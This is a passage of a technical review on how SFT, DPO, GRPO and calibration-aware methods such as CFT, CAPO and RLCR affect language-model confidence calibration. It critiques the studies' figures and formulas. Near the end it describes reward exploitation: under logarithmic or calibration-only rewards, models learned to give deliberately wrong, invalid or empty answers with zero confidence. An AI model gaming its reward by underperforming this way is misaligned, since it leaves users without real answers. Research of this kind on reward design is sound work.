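GRPO was more accurate and SFT was better calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Across all 12 comparisons, GRPO raised accuracy by an average of 5.9 points and lowered ECE by 5.0, so higher accuracy again accounts for the whole improvement in ECE. The unfamiliar benchmarks closely resembled the training data and had the same kinds of labels, so SFT's good results on them are compatible with the damage that Huang and colleagues found when they moved from general instructions to an exam.

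The comparison of methods is seriously confounded because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the SFT models answered at once. Yaldiz and colleagues showed how much reasoning affects this confidence signal. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, between 95% and almost 100% of the decisions had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label, the decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision was again nearly certain. The decision token merely repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, as Damani and colleagues had also argued. SFT on answers that follow reasoning, or GRPO without reasoning, would show how much of the gap in ECE comes from the training method.

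Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO could not calibrate these models because the models sampled almost no responses with moderate confidence for GRPO to reinforce. They expect GRPO to make a calibrated model overconfident as well, but like Xie and colleagues, they started from overconfident Qwen3 models and did not test this. They also used the test set to pick each run's best checkpoint, which inflates the reported accuracy of both methods.

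The proposed remedy trains the decision token separately during GRPO. The target is full confidence when the decision is right and equal probability for all $K$ options when it is wrong. Average ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.085 with no loss of accuracy, but stayed above SFT's 0.063. The targets may partly explain the remaining gap. If a share $q$ of a group of decisions is right, the confidence that minimises this loss is $q + (1-q)/K$. With two options, that is 85% confidence when only 70% of decisions are right.

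Yaldiz and colleagues also corrected the confidence after training, using isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy on a labelled sample. This lowered the GRPO models' average ECE from 0.113 to 0.046 on the moderation data, close to SFT's 0.042, and from 0.153 to 0.085 on XSTest, where SFT's was 0.090. The curve cannot repair a poor ranking because it never reverses the order of two answers, and the study does not report AUROC, which measures ranking.

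### A lower ECE after DPO in TUR-DPO

The results in *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict these, with an average ECE of 0.112 after SFT and 0.101 after DPO. Their own method lowers ECE to 0.087. It breaks each answer into a small graph of claims, rewards well-supported reasoning, and gives less weight to preference pairs whose graphs look unreliable.

Abas and colleagues start DPO from the SFT model, whereas Xie and colleagues treat SFT as a competing method that trains the confidence signal directly. DPO lowered ECE relative to the starting model in both studies, from 0.112 to 0.101 in one and from 0.163 to 0.117 in the other. Accuracy also rose in both, with the models of Abas and colleagues improving from 52.3% to 58.7% on GSM8K.

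The two studies also use different confidence signals. Abas and colleagues took confidence from a verifier that estimates whether each claim in an answer is correct, and from a judge model where one was available. They adjusted the verifier's probabilities with temperature scaling on held-out data. Their ECE therefore mainly measures how well outside models assess the answers, and it can improve when DPO makes the answers easier to assess. It is weak evidence about the trained model's own token probabilities or its yes/no check, so the two studies do not conflict.

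The size of the improvement in *TUR-DPO* is also uncertain. Abas and colleagues give 0.101 and 0.087 both as averages over all tasks and as results for GSM8K alone. Their breakdown by confidence level is hard to reconcile with either description, because the largest gap it lists for DPO is 0.092, which is below 0.101.

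## Overconfidence after DPO on multiple-choice questions, and how it was repaired

Xie and colleagues started from a model that was already overconfident, so their experiment could not show whether preference training had caused the problem. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied released models that had already been through preference training. They proposed an explanation for the overconfidence, then trained the models further to correct it. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, they plotted calibration after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. Its ECE after DPO was 0.195.

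### Single-letter answers and two kinds of ECE

The model gets a question with four options and must reply with only one letter. Its confidence in a letter is that letter's probability divided by the combined probability of all four, as in Xie and colleagues' label tasks.

The ECE used so far is confidence ECE, which compares the probability of the model's chosen letter with how often that choice is right. Classwise ECE covers all four letters. For each letter, it groups questions by the probability the model gave that letter, then compares that probability with how often the letter was correct in each group. It then averages the errors over the letters.

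Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 0.91 to its chosen letter and 0.03 to each of the other three, but is right only 70% of the time. Its confidence ECE is 0.21. If choices and errors are spread evenly over the letters, each letter gets 0.91 on a quarter of the questions, with a gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy. On the other three quarters, it gets 0.03 but is correct 10% of the time, a gap of 0.07. Classwise ECE is then 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.07, or 0.105. Overconfidence spread evenly over the letters thus gives a classwise ECE about half as large as the confidence ECE. Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu fits this pattern closely, with a classwise ECE of 0.095 and a confidence ECE of 0.195.

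### Preference collapse with a 70/30 split

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours one answer more strongly than people did. The idea comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They start from the best possible policy under the RLHF objective, which DPO shares. For two answers, it follows the formula given earlier for DPO on yes/no verdicts, with the share of people who prefer an answer in place of the share of correct answers. The trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the human odds to the power $1/\beta$. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the result depends heavily on the reference model and on $\beta$:

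| Reference model's split | $\beta$ | Trained model's split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 90/10 |
| 20/80 | 1 | 37/63 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 |

The trained model matches the human split only in the first row. In the second, the reference model already favours the answer most people preferred, which adds to the human preference. In the third, the reference model favours the other answer strongly enough to outweigh the human preference, so the trained model favours the answer most people rejected. The last row uses DPO's original default for $\beta$. All four rows show values at the optimum, which a short training run may not reach.

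In 2024, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, their reference model, and found that it usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suggest that the imbalance comes from differences in length, since longer answers have lower probabilities.

### How direct the evidence is

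The length effect cannot affect multiple-choice letters, because each is a single token. The link between preference collapse and overconfidence on exams is therefore an inference. A model that learns to concentrate probability on one of two long answers may also learn to concentrate it on one of four letters. Xiao and colleagues show that the models are overconfident, but they do not compare any model's preferences with how human judges split. A more direct test would use pairs judged by many people, train models with several values of $\beta$, and check whether the models with the most exaggerated preferences were also the most overconfident.

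The choice of models also weakens the case. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they chose four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The download link for the Tülu model leads to the final release, which had further reinforcement learning after DPO.

Vicuna-7B is a stronger counterexample. The paper lists it as trained with RLHF, but its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 user-shared conversations with no preference training, and its ECE was still 0.142. Ordinary instruction tuning can evidently produce much of this overconfidence, as Huang and colleagues found on MMLU.

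### The calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Because a model that only guesses can still have an ECE of zero, Xiao and colleagues define a target: the most accurate model whose ECE is zero. Let $a^*$ be the target's accuracy and $a$ the accuracy of the model under study. Target calibration error (TCE) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. It is the absolute difference between the two for each letter, averaged over all letters and questions. The researchers prove that classwise ECE never exceeds TCE, and that for any accuracy $a$ there is some model with

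$$C\,|a^* - a| \;\le\; \text{TCE} \;\le\; 2\,|a^* - a|$$

for a positive constant $C$ whose size they leave open. If the target is right 60% of the time, some model with 50% accuracy has a TCE, and therefore a classwise ECE, of at most 0.20. Models less accurate than the target are in the calibratable regime, where perfect calibration need not cost any accuracy. Models more accurate than the target are in the non-calibratable regime, where ECE must be above zero.

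These bounds constrain real models less than they seem to. The upper bound shows that a model with low calibration error exists, but a trained model of the same accuracy can have an error far above the bound. The lower bound applies to TCE, which can be large when ECE is small, so it does not give a minimum ECE for the non-calibratable regime. That regime follows from the definition alone, because if the target is the most accurate model with zero ECE, any more accurate model must have nonzero ECE.

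The assumptions also conflict. The theorems allow a model to represent any probability distribution, so a model could give every correct answer a probability of 1, which would mean perfect accuracy and zero ECE. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by making the target depend on what current architectures and training methods can achieve, but they say that nobody knows how to calculate the target's accuracy.

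Even a limited model can be calibrated without losing accuracy if its probabilities can be adjusted after training. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whichever letter it chooses. Its probabilities can be set to 80% for that letter and to the observed frequencies for the other three. This makes both kinds of ECE zero without changing the model's answers, so any trade-off between accuracy and calibration must come from how training works.

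### Calibration-aware fine-tuning and temperature scaling

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is simpler than its name suggests. Xiao and colleagues took 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA and trained each model for five passes with the ordinary SFT loss on the correct letter:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

An explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference here, so they left it out. They credit the improvement to domain knowledge, although they say in their appendix that this version learns patterns rather than knowledge. A more direct explanation is that the loss is a proper scoring rule applied to the token that later serves as the confidence signal. Xie and colleagues calibrated their yes/no self-check the same way.

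The main baseline was temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by a constant $T$. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they sum to 1. With $T = 2$, the probabilities 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 become about 0.65, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The researchers chose the $T$ with the lowest ECE on a validation set.

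The table gives accuracy in per cent, then confidence ECE. The familiar test has 2,000 questions from the three training benchmarks, and the unfamiliar test has 2,000 from ARC-Challenge.

| Model and test | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, familiar | 62.3 / 0.195 | 62.3 / 0.113 | 64.1 / 0.024 | 83.4 / 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B, familiar | 43.4 / 0.142 | 43.4 / 0.060 | 44.8 / 0.038 | 60.2 / 0.047 |
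| OLMo-2-7B, familiar | 62.1 / 0.156 | 62.1 / 0.067 | 66.1 / 0.054 | 85.1 / 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B, familiar | 63.3 / 0.201 | 63.3 / 0.080 | 65.1 / 0.065 | 83.0 / 0.098 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, ARC | 78.1 / 0.121 | 78.1 / 0.068 | 80.0 / 0.069 | 79.9 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B, ARC | 52.3 / 0.085 | 52.3 / 0.022 | 61.7 / 0.033 | 60.4 / 0.067 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 66.4 / 0.133 | 66.4 / 0.116 | 70.9 / 0.023 | 71.0 / 0.078 |
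| Mistral-7B, ARC | 75.7 / 0.132 | 75.7 / 0.099 | 78.6 / 0.042 | 77.7 / 0.073 |

According to the paper's introduction, CFT lowered ECE on familiar questions from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. Accuracy rose only 2.2 points on average while ECE fell 12.8, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. By contrast, when Xie and colleagues used DPO and GRPO, ECE on the label tasks fell only because accuracy rose. The best result, 0.024, is close to the limit of what this test can detect, since by a rough calculation even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.02 on 2,000 questions.

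CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear. CFT had the lower confidence ECE for all four models on familiar questions, but for only two of the four on ARC. Temperature scaling had the lower classwise ECE for all four models on familiar questions, and CFT barely reduced OLMo's, from 0.087 to 0.080. Overconfidence in some answer letters partly offset underconfidence in others, so confidence ECE did not capture some of the remaining error.

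Xiao and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 14 confidence groups instead of ten, and CFT did better on confidence ECE in five of the eight comparisons. The ranking reversed for OLMo on ARC, where the ECE of temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027 and that of CFT rose from 0.023 to 0.057. Regrouping the same predictions would rarely change ECE that much, so the two sets of results may come from different runs.

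The label smoothing baseline is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced overconfidence, but here it left Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu with an ECE of 0.190, compared with 0.024 for CFT, which uses unsmoothed labels. The paper does not explain the difference or give the amount of smoothing.

### Adding the question text and a calibration penalty

Regularised CFT aims for higher accuracy. Its SFT loss covers the question as well as the answer, and a second loss limits overconfidence. Each pass through the data has four steps:

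1. Group the training questions by the model's confidence in its chosen letter.
2. Calculate the share of right answers in each group.
3. Set a target for each question. The chosen letter gets the group's accuracy, and the other three share the rest in the order the model ranked them.
4. Train on the SFT loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target.

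If the model assigns its chosen letter a probability above 90% on 500 questions and is right on 350 of them, the target probability for its chosen letter on those questions is 70%. These accuracies are measured on the training questions, so the targets will be too high if the model has begun to memorise those questions and gets more of them right than it would on new ones.

The penalty did little at the strength Xiao and colleagues recommend:

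| Model | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 89.6 / 0.088 | 83.4 / 0.090 | 43.7 / 0.018 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2 / 0.122 | 60.2 / 0.047 | 38.8 / 0.105 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 88.5 / 0.100 | 85.1 / 0.099 | 49.0 / 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9 / 0.098 | 83.0 / 0.098 | 42.2 / 0.037 |

At $\lambda = 1$, three of the four models lost 3 to 8 points of accuracy, with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna's calibration improved, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. With the penalty alone, accuracy fell to about 25%, because a model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence satisfies the penalty perfectly.

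The accuracies are suspiciously high. Training on 3,000 questions without the penalty apparently raised Vicuna from 43% to 83% on a mixture of academic and medical exams, although on ARC, regularised CFT was no more accurate than plain CFT. The high accuracies may have arisen because some test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The paper also describes the training set inconsistently, both as 3,000 questions from all three benchmarks combined and as 3,500 from MedMCQA alone. Until someone repeats the experiment with a verified split, the large accuracy gains are weak evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

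### Chat quality and multi-step reasoning

CFT seems to have left most of the models' chat ability intact. On AlpacaEval, a judge model preferred the CFT version to the original in 51.7% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, 46.5% for Vicuna, 62.5% for OLMo and 47.0% for Mistral. Scores against fixed GPT-4-class opponents changed by at most 1.3 points. OLMo's 62.5% is puzzling, since its score against the fixed AlpacaEval opponent fell from 24.2 to 22.9. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests, another behaviour that preference training often teaches.

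The results provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning, because the model must answer without any working and the letter's probability reflects what it can answer at once. Yaldiz and colleagues found that after written reasoning, the model almost always gives its answer token a probability close to 1. CFT never trains the model on letters that follow reasoning, so the model's calibration may not carry over to them. Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

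### Reward models that favour stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested models answering immediately and after step-by-step reasoning. They measured confidence as a score from 0 to 10 that the model stated after its answer. They suspected that the reward models used in RLHF give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence.

To test this, they took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In two of the comparisons, both answers were identical except for the score. The table gives results for a Llama-3-8B reward model before and after they corrected it:

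| Reward model's choice | Original | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer over worse, no confidence stated | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with low confidence over worse with high | 48% | 69% |
| High confidence over low, same better answer | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same worse answer | 94% | 38% |

The original reward model almost always favoured high confidence, even on worse answers. When the worse answer had high stated confidence and the better one had low, the model could no longer pick the better answer.

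The first remedy, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence on both the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, and minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, \text{high}) - R(y_c, \text{low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, \text{low}) - R(y_r, \text{high})\big)$$

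where $R$ is the reward. This needs no answer key, but "chosen" means only better than the alternative. If both answers are wrong, the loss still teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in the chosen one. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping pairs with a wide gap in quality.

PPO-C, the second remedy, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, calculates the reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and adjusts it:

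$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards. If the average is 2, an answer worth 3 earns 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer worth 1 earns 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with a confidence of 0.1. Because the formula is linear in $s$, the model does best by stating a confidence of 1 when it expects an above-average reward and 0 when it expects a below-average one. Unlike the Brier score, the formula gives no incentive to state 70% when the chance of being right is 70%.

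Averaging the published results over two models (Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), both prompting styles and six benchmarks gives:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 56.7% | 0.378 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 59.4% | 0.362 | 0.555 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 59.2% | 0.388 | 0.533 |
| PPO-M | 59.9% | 0.307 | 0.562 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.298 | 0.563 |

Standard PPO lowered ECE in 13 of the 24 cases and on average, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. Its training prompts never asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model's bias could have little direct effect. When the researchers added such prompts and kept the biased reward model, ECE rose and AUROC fell, which is better evidence that the bias causes harm. Both remedies lowered ECE by about 6 points compared with standard PPO, but AUROC stayed near chance. The models mostly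 learned to state lower confidence and improved little at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A version for DPO worked better. Leng and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO and trained it further on the same kind of pairs, adding the two confidence comparisons to the usual DPO loss. Average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. DPO on the same data without the confidence comparisons reached an ECE of 0.283 and an AUROC of 0.575, so the extra data accounts for part of the gain. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, the full method lowered ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718, while accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.6%. Preference pairs that also compare confidence can therefore make a model's stated confidence in worked solutions more informative.

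## Reinforcement learning on correctness alone and with a reward for calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues corrected reward models that gave higher scores to confident wording. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually replaces the reward model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. The reward does not depend on confidence, so a confident error gets the same 0 as a hesitant one, but training on this reward still changes the model's confidence.

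### GRPO's loss on pairs of answers

Wang and colleagues explain part of the change with the pairwise form of GRPO mentioned earlier. Let $R_i$ be the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$, $\bar R$ the group's average reward, and $s_i$ the answer's average log-probability per token, which also serves as the confidence signal here. Without the division by the standard deviation, each answer's advantage is $R_i - \bar R$, and

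$$\sum_{i} (R_i - \bar R)\, s_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Each mixed pair (one right answer and one wrong) contributes its confidence gap, $s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}$. GRPO therefore acts like a loss equal to minus the gap. Because this loss is linear, widening an already wide gap lowers it as much as correcting a pair in the wrong order.

Take two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The logistic loss in the last column is explained below.

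| | Gap on question A | Gap on question B | Linear loss | Pairs in the right order | Logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1.03 |
| After | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1.13 |

The linear loss has fallen, but the model is now more confident in the wrong answer on question B. The general proof uses the same weakness. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but makes a negative linear loss ten times as negative, so a model can keep reducing the loss without ranking its answers any better.

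This means that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that it "inevitably" works against calibration. GRPO pushes every mixed pair in the right direction, but the ranking can still get worse because all the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that helps on one question can hurt on another. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy questions and raises the probabilities of right and wrong answers together. In their experiments, the ranking got steadily worse during training while accuracy rose. They computed the AUROC separately for each question and averaged the results. This is a stricter test than the usual AUROC because a model gets no credit for being less confident on hard questions than on easy ones.

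### A logistic loss on the same pairs

Their remedy, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), replaces the straight line with a curve. For a gap $g$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-g/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is 0.5 for the larger of their two models. In the example above, this loss rises from 1.03 to 1.13, so it registers the damage to question B. The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-g/\tau)$, which is 0.20 for the gap of 0.7 and 0.60 for the gap of −0.2. The misranked pair therefore gets three times the weight.

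This is SimPO's loss with no margin and a $\beta$ of 2, applied to pairs that the model has just sampled. A preference loss can therefore repair a ranking that reinforcement learning on correctness has damaged. Xie and colleagues found that DPO made the ranking worse on GSM8K, but their rejected solutions were empty strings, so the model had no wrong answers to rank.

CAPO also skips right answers that are very improbable under the original model, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that are highly probable under it, since these may contain only a small mistake. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell. The filter alone did not improve GRPO's ranking, so the improvement must come from the new loss.

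Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the 1.5B model's AUROC was 0.63 after GRPO and 0.78 after CAPO, and the 7B model's was 0.54 and 0.79. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or slightly higher. The team also sampled 16 solutions per problem and chose the final answer with the highest total confidence. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, CAPO scored 25.3% against GRPO's 20.3% at 1.5B, and 38.3% against 33.3% at 7B. Each gain is about three problems out of 60, so the evidence that CAPO improves answer selection is much weaker than the evidence that it improves ranking.

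### Rising confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed the confidence of Qwen3-8B during GRPO training. Its average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper also reports that calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but this is not the usual ECE. It is "positive calibration error", which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The text attributes the two figures to AIME 2024, while in the results table they are averages over five benchmarks:

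| Model and confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Untrained, stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| GRPO, stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

For AIME 2024 alone, the table shows a rise from 0.431 to 0.505. Ordinary ECE fell with both signals, as it did when Xie and colleagues used GRPO, because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

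The rise in positive calibration error is hard to interpret. The printed definition makes it one part of the ECE, so it can never exceed the ECE, but after GRPO it is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The code may average over only the overconfident answers. The confidence figures also conflict with the table. On AIME 2024 after GRPO, the model has a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%, which implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the table lists 0.370. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm because it appears with both confidence signals and agrees with what Wang and colleagues found on other models.

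### A joint reward for correctness and confidence

CAPO improves the ranking of answers, but a log-probability per token is not a percentage that a reader can use. Damani and colleagues instead train the model to state a calibrated number. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

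$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

A model might exploit such a reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, for a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

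$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term on the right is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right and its second choice 20%. The last column replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty, $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one:

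| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best answer, honest | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Best answer, overconfident | 30% | 0.9 | −0.27 | −1.34 |
| Second choice, honest | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score, the model earns the most by giving its best answer with honest confidence, but with the logarithmic penalty it can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer, even though both are proper scoring rules. A proper rule makes honest confidence optimal once the model has chosen an answer, but it can still influence which answer the model chooses. When an answer is unlikely to be right, the expected logarithmic penalty for uncertainty can exceed the expected reward for correctness. A deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher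 than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Making a right answer worth 5 points instead of 1 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues tested this in a small guessing game, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. The logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse on real questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives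 general conditions under which a reward cannot be exploited in this way, and shows that this exploitation can also happen on practical datasets.

The proof describes the best possible policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. The proof also implies that RLCR gives only a weak incentive to answer hard questions correctly. At a stated confidence $q$, the reward for a right answer is only $2q$ higher than for a wrong one. At a calibrated confidence of 5%, this gap is 0.10, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would offset much of this reduction, but Damani and colleagues removed that step.

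### Six confidence measures on HotpotQA

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that the training data would include questions the model could not answer reliably. The test questions kept both necessary paragraphs.

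Accuracy was 63.0% with the correctness reward and 62.1% with RLCR, a difference well within the margin of error of three points. ECE was 0.37 and 0.03. The model trained on correctness alone had never had to state a confidence during training, so the researchers added a prompt for one at test time. They also measured its confidence in four other ways, without changing its answers:

| Confidence measure | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
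| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Linear probe on the model's internal state | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Classifier trained with the logarithmic penalty | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Classifier trained with the Brier score | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| RLCR, with its own answers | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The first five rows describe the same answers from the same model. Anyone who measured only the stated percentage would conclude that the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The answer's token probabilities ranked those answers slightly better than RLCR ranked its own, though the difference is within the margin of error. These probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but the comparison did not include a correction after training, such as isotonic regression, which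 could have lowered them without spoiling the ranking.

The stated percentage was almost always close to 100%, which explains all three scores in its row. If every answer has a confidence of 1, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, here 37%, and every pair of answers ties on confidence. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.53, so training on correctness improved ECE on this task by reducing errors.

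A constant confidence of 63% would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.233 on these answers. The linear probe does no better, and RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only about a tenth lower. Most of RLCR's improvement in ECE therefore comes from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct.

The classifiers were full 7B models that read the question and the finished solution and estimated whether the answer was right. They came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but require a second large model. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward for calibration alone. When they applied it to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they started from a model already trained on correctness and applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence,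 accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained on correctness alone wrote such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also gave lower ECE than the correctness reward on OLMo-2-7B (0.09 versus 0.38) and, by a smaller margin, on Qwen3-8B (0.23 versus 0.36).

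### Mathematics problems

For mathematics, the researchers trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and averaged the results over three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
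| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| SFT on uncertainty analyses, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Here the separate classifier ranked answers better than plain RLCR and had the same ECE. RLCR matched the classifier only after brief SFT on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written the uncertainty analyses. Before that, the model's own analyses were generic and rarely referred to specific solution steps.

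As a side effect of the SFT, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning on other kinds of questions but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. This lowered its accuracy on those questions to 43.8%. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer raised this accuracy to 49.8%.

Although average ECE fell with the calibration reward, ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.05 to 0.12. It fell from 0.43 to 0.12 on MATH-500 and from 0.30 to 0.05 on Big-Math. The model trained on correctness alone answered 90.6% of GSM8K problems correctly, so its near-certain confidence was already close to its accuracy.

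### Six unfamiliar benchmarks

Damani and colleagues then tested the two HotpotQA models on six benchmarks that neither had trained on. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The first three columns of figures list the correctness reward first and RLCR second.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | RLCR's approximate mean confidence |
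| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 12.4 / 12.1 | 0.88 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | 39.5 / 41.5 | 0.60 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.58 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6 / 45.4 | 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 / 60.8 | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 / 86.3 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.74 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8 / 91.3 | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.61 |
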